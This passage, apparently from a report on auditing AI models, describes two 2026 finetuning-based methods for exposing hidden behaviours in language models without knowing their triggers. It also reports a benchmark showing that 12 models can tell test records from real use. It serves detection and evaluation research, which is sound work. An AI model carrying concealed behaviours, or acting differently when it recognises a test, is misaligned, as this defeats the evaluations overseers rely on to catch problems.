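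Two methods from late 2026 aim to find hidden behaviours without a hypothesis about what they are. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) compares a suspect model's internal activity on ordinary text with that of a version that lacks the hidden behaviour. The investigator needs this clean version but does not need to know the behaviour or what triggers it. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) retrains a limited part of the model for a short time on a small, fixed set of examples. In controlled tests, this brought out hidden behaviours without the inputs that normally trigger them, though nobody has yet compared it with other auditing methods. Both methods require more access than a customer who can only send queries has.

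Even a well-chosen question may fail if a model behaves differently when it recognises a test. In *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026), 12 models distinguished records of tests from records of real use with scores of 0.76 to 0.89, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.
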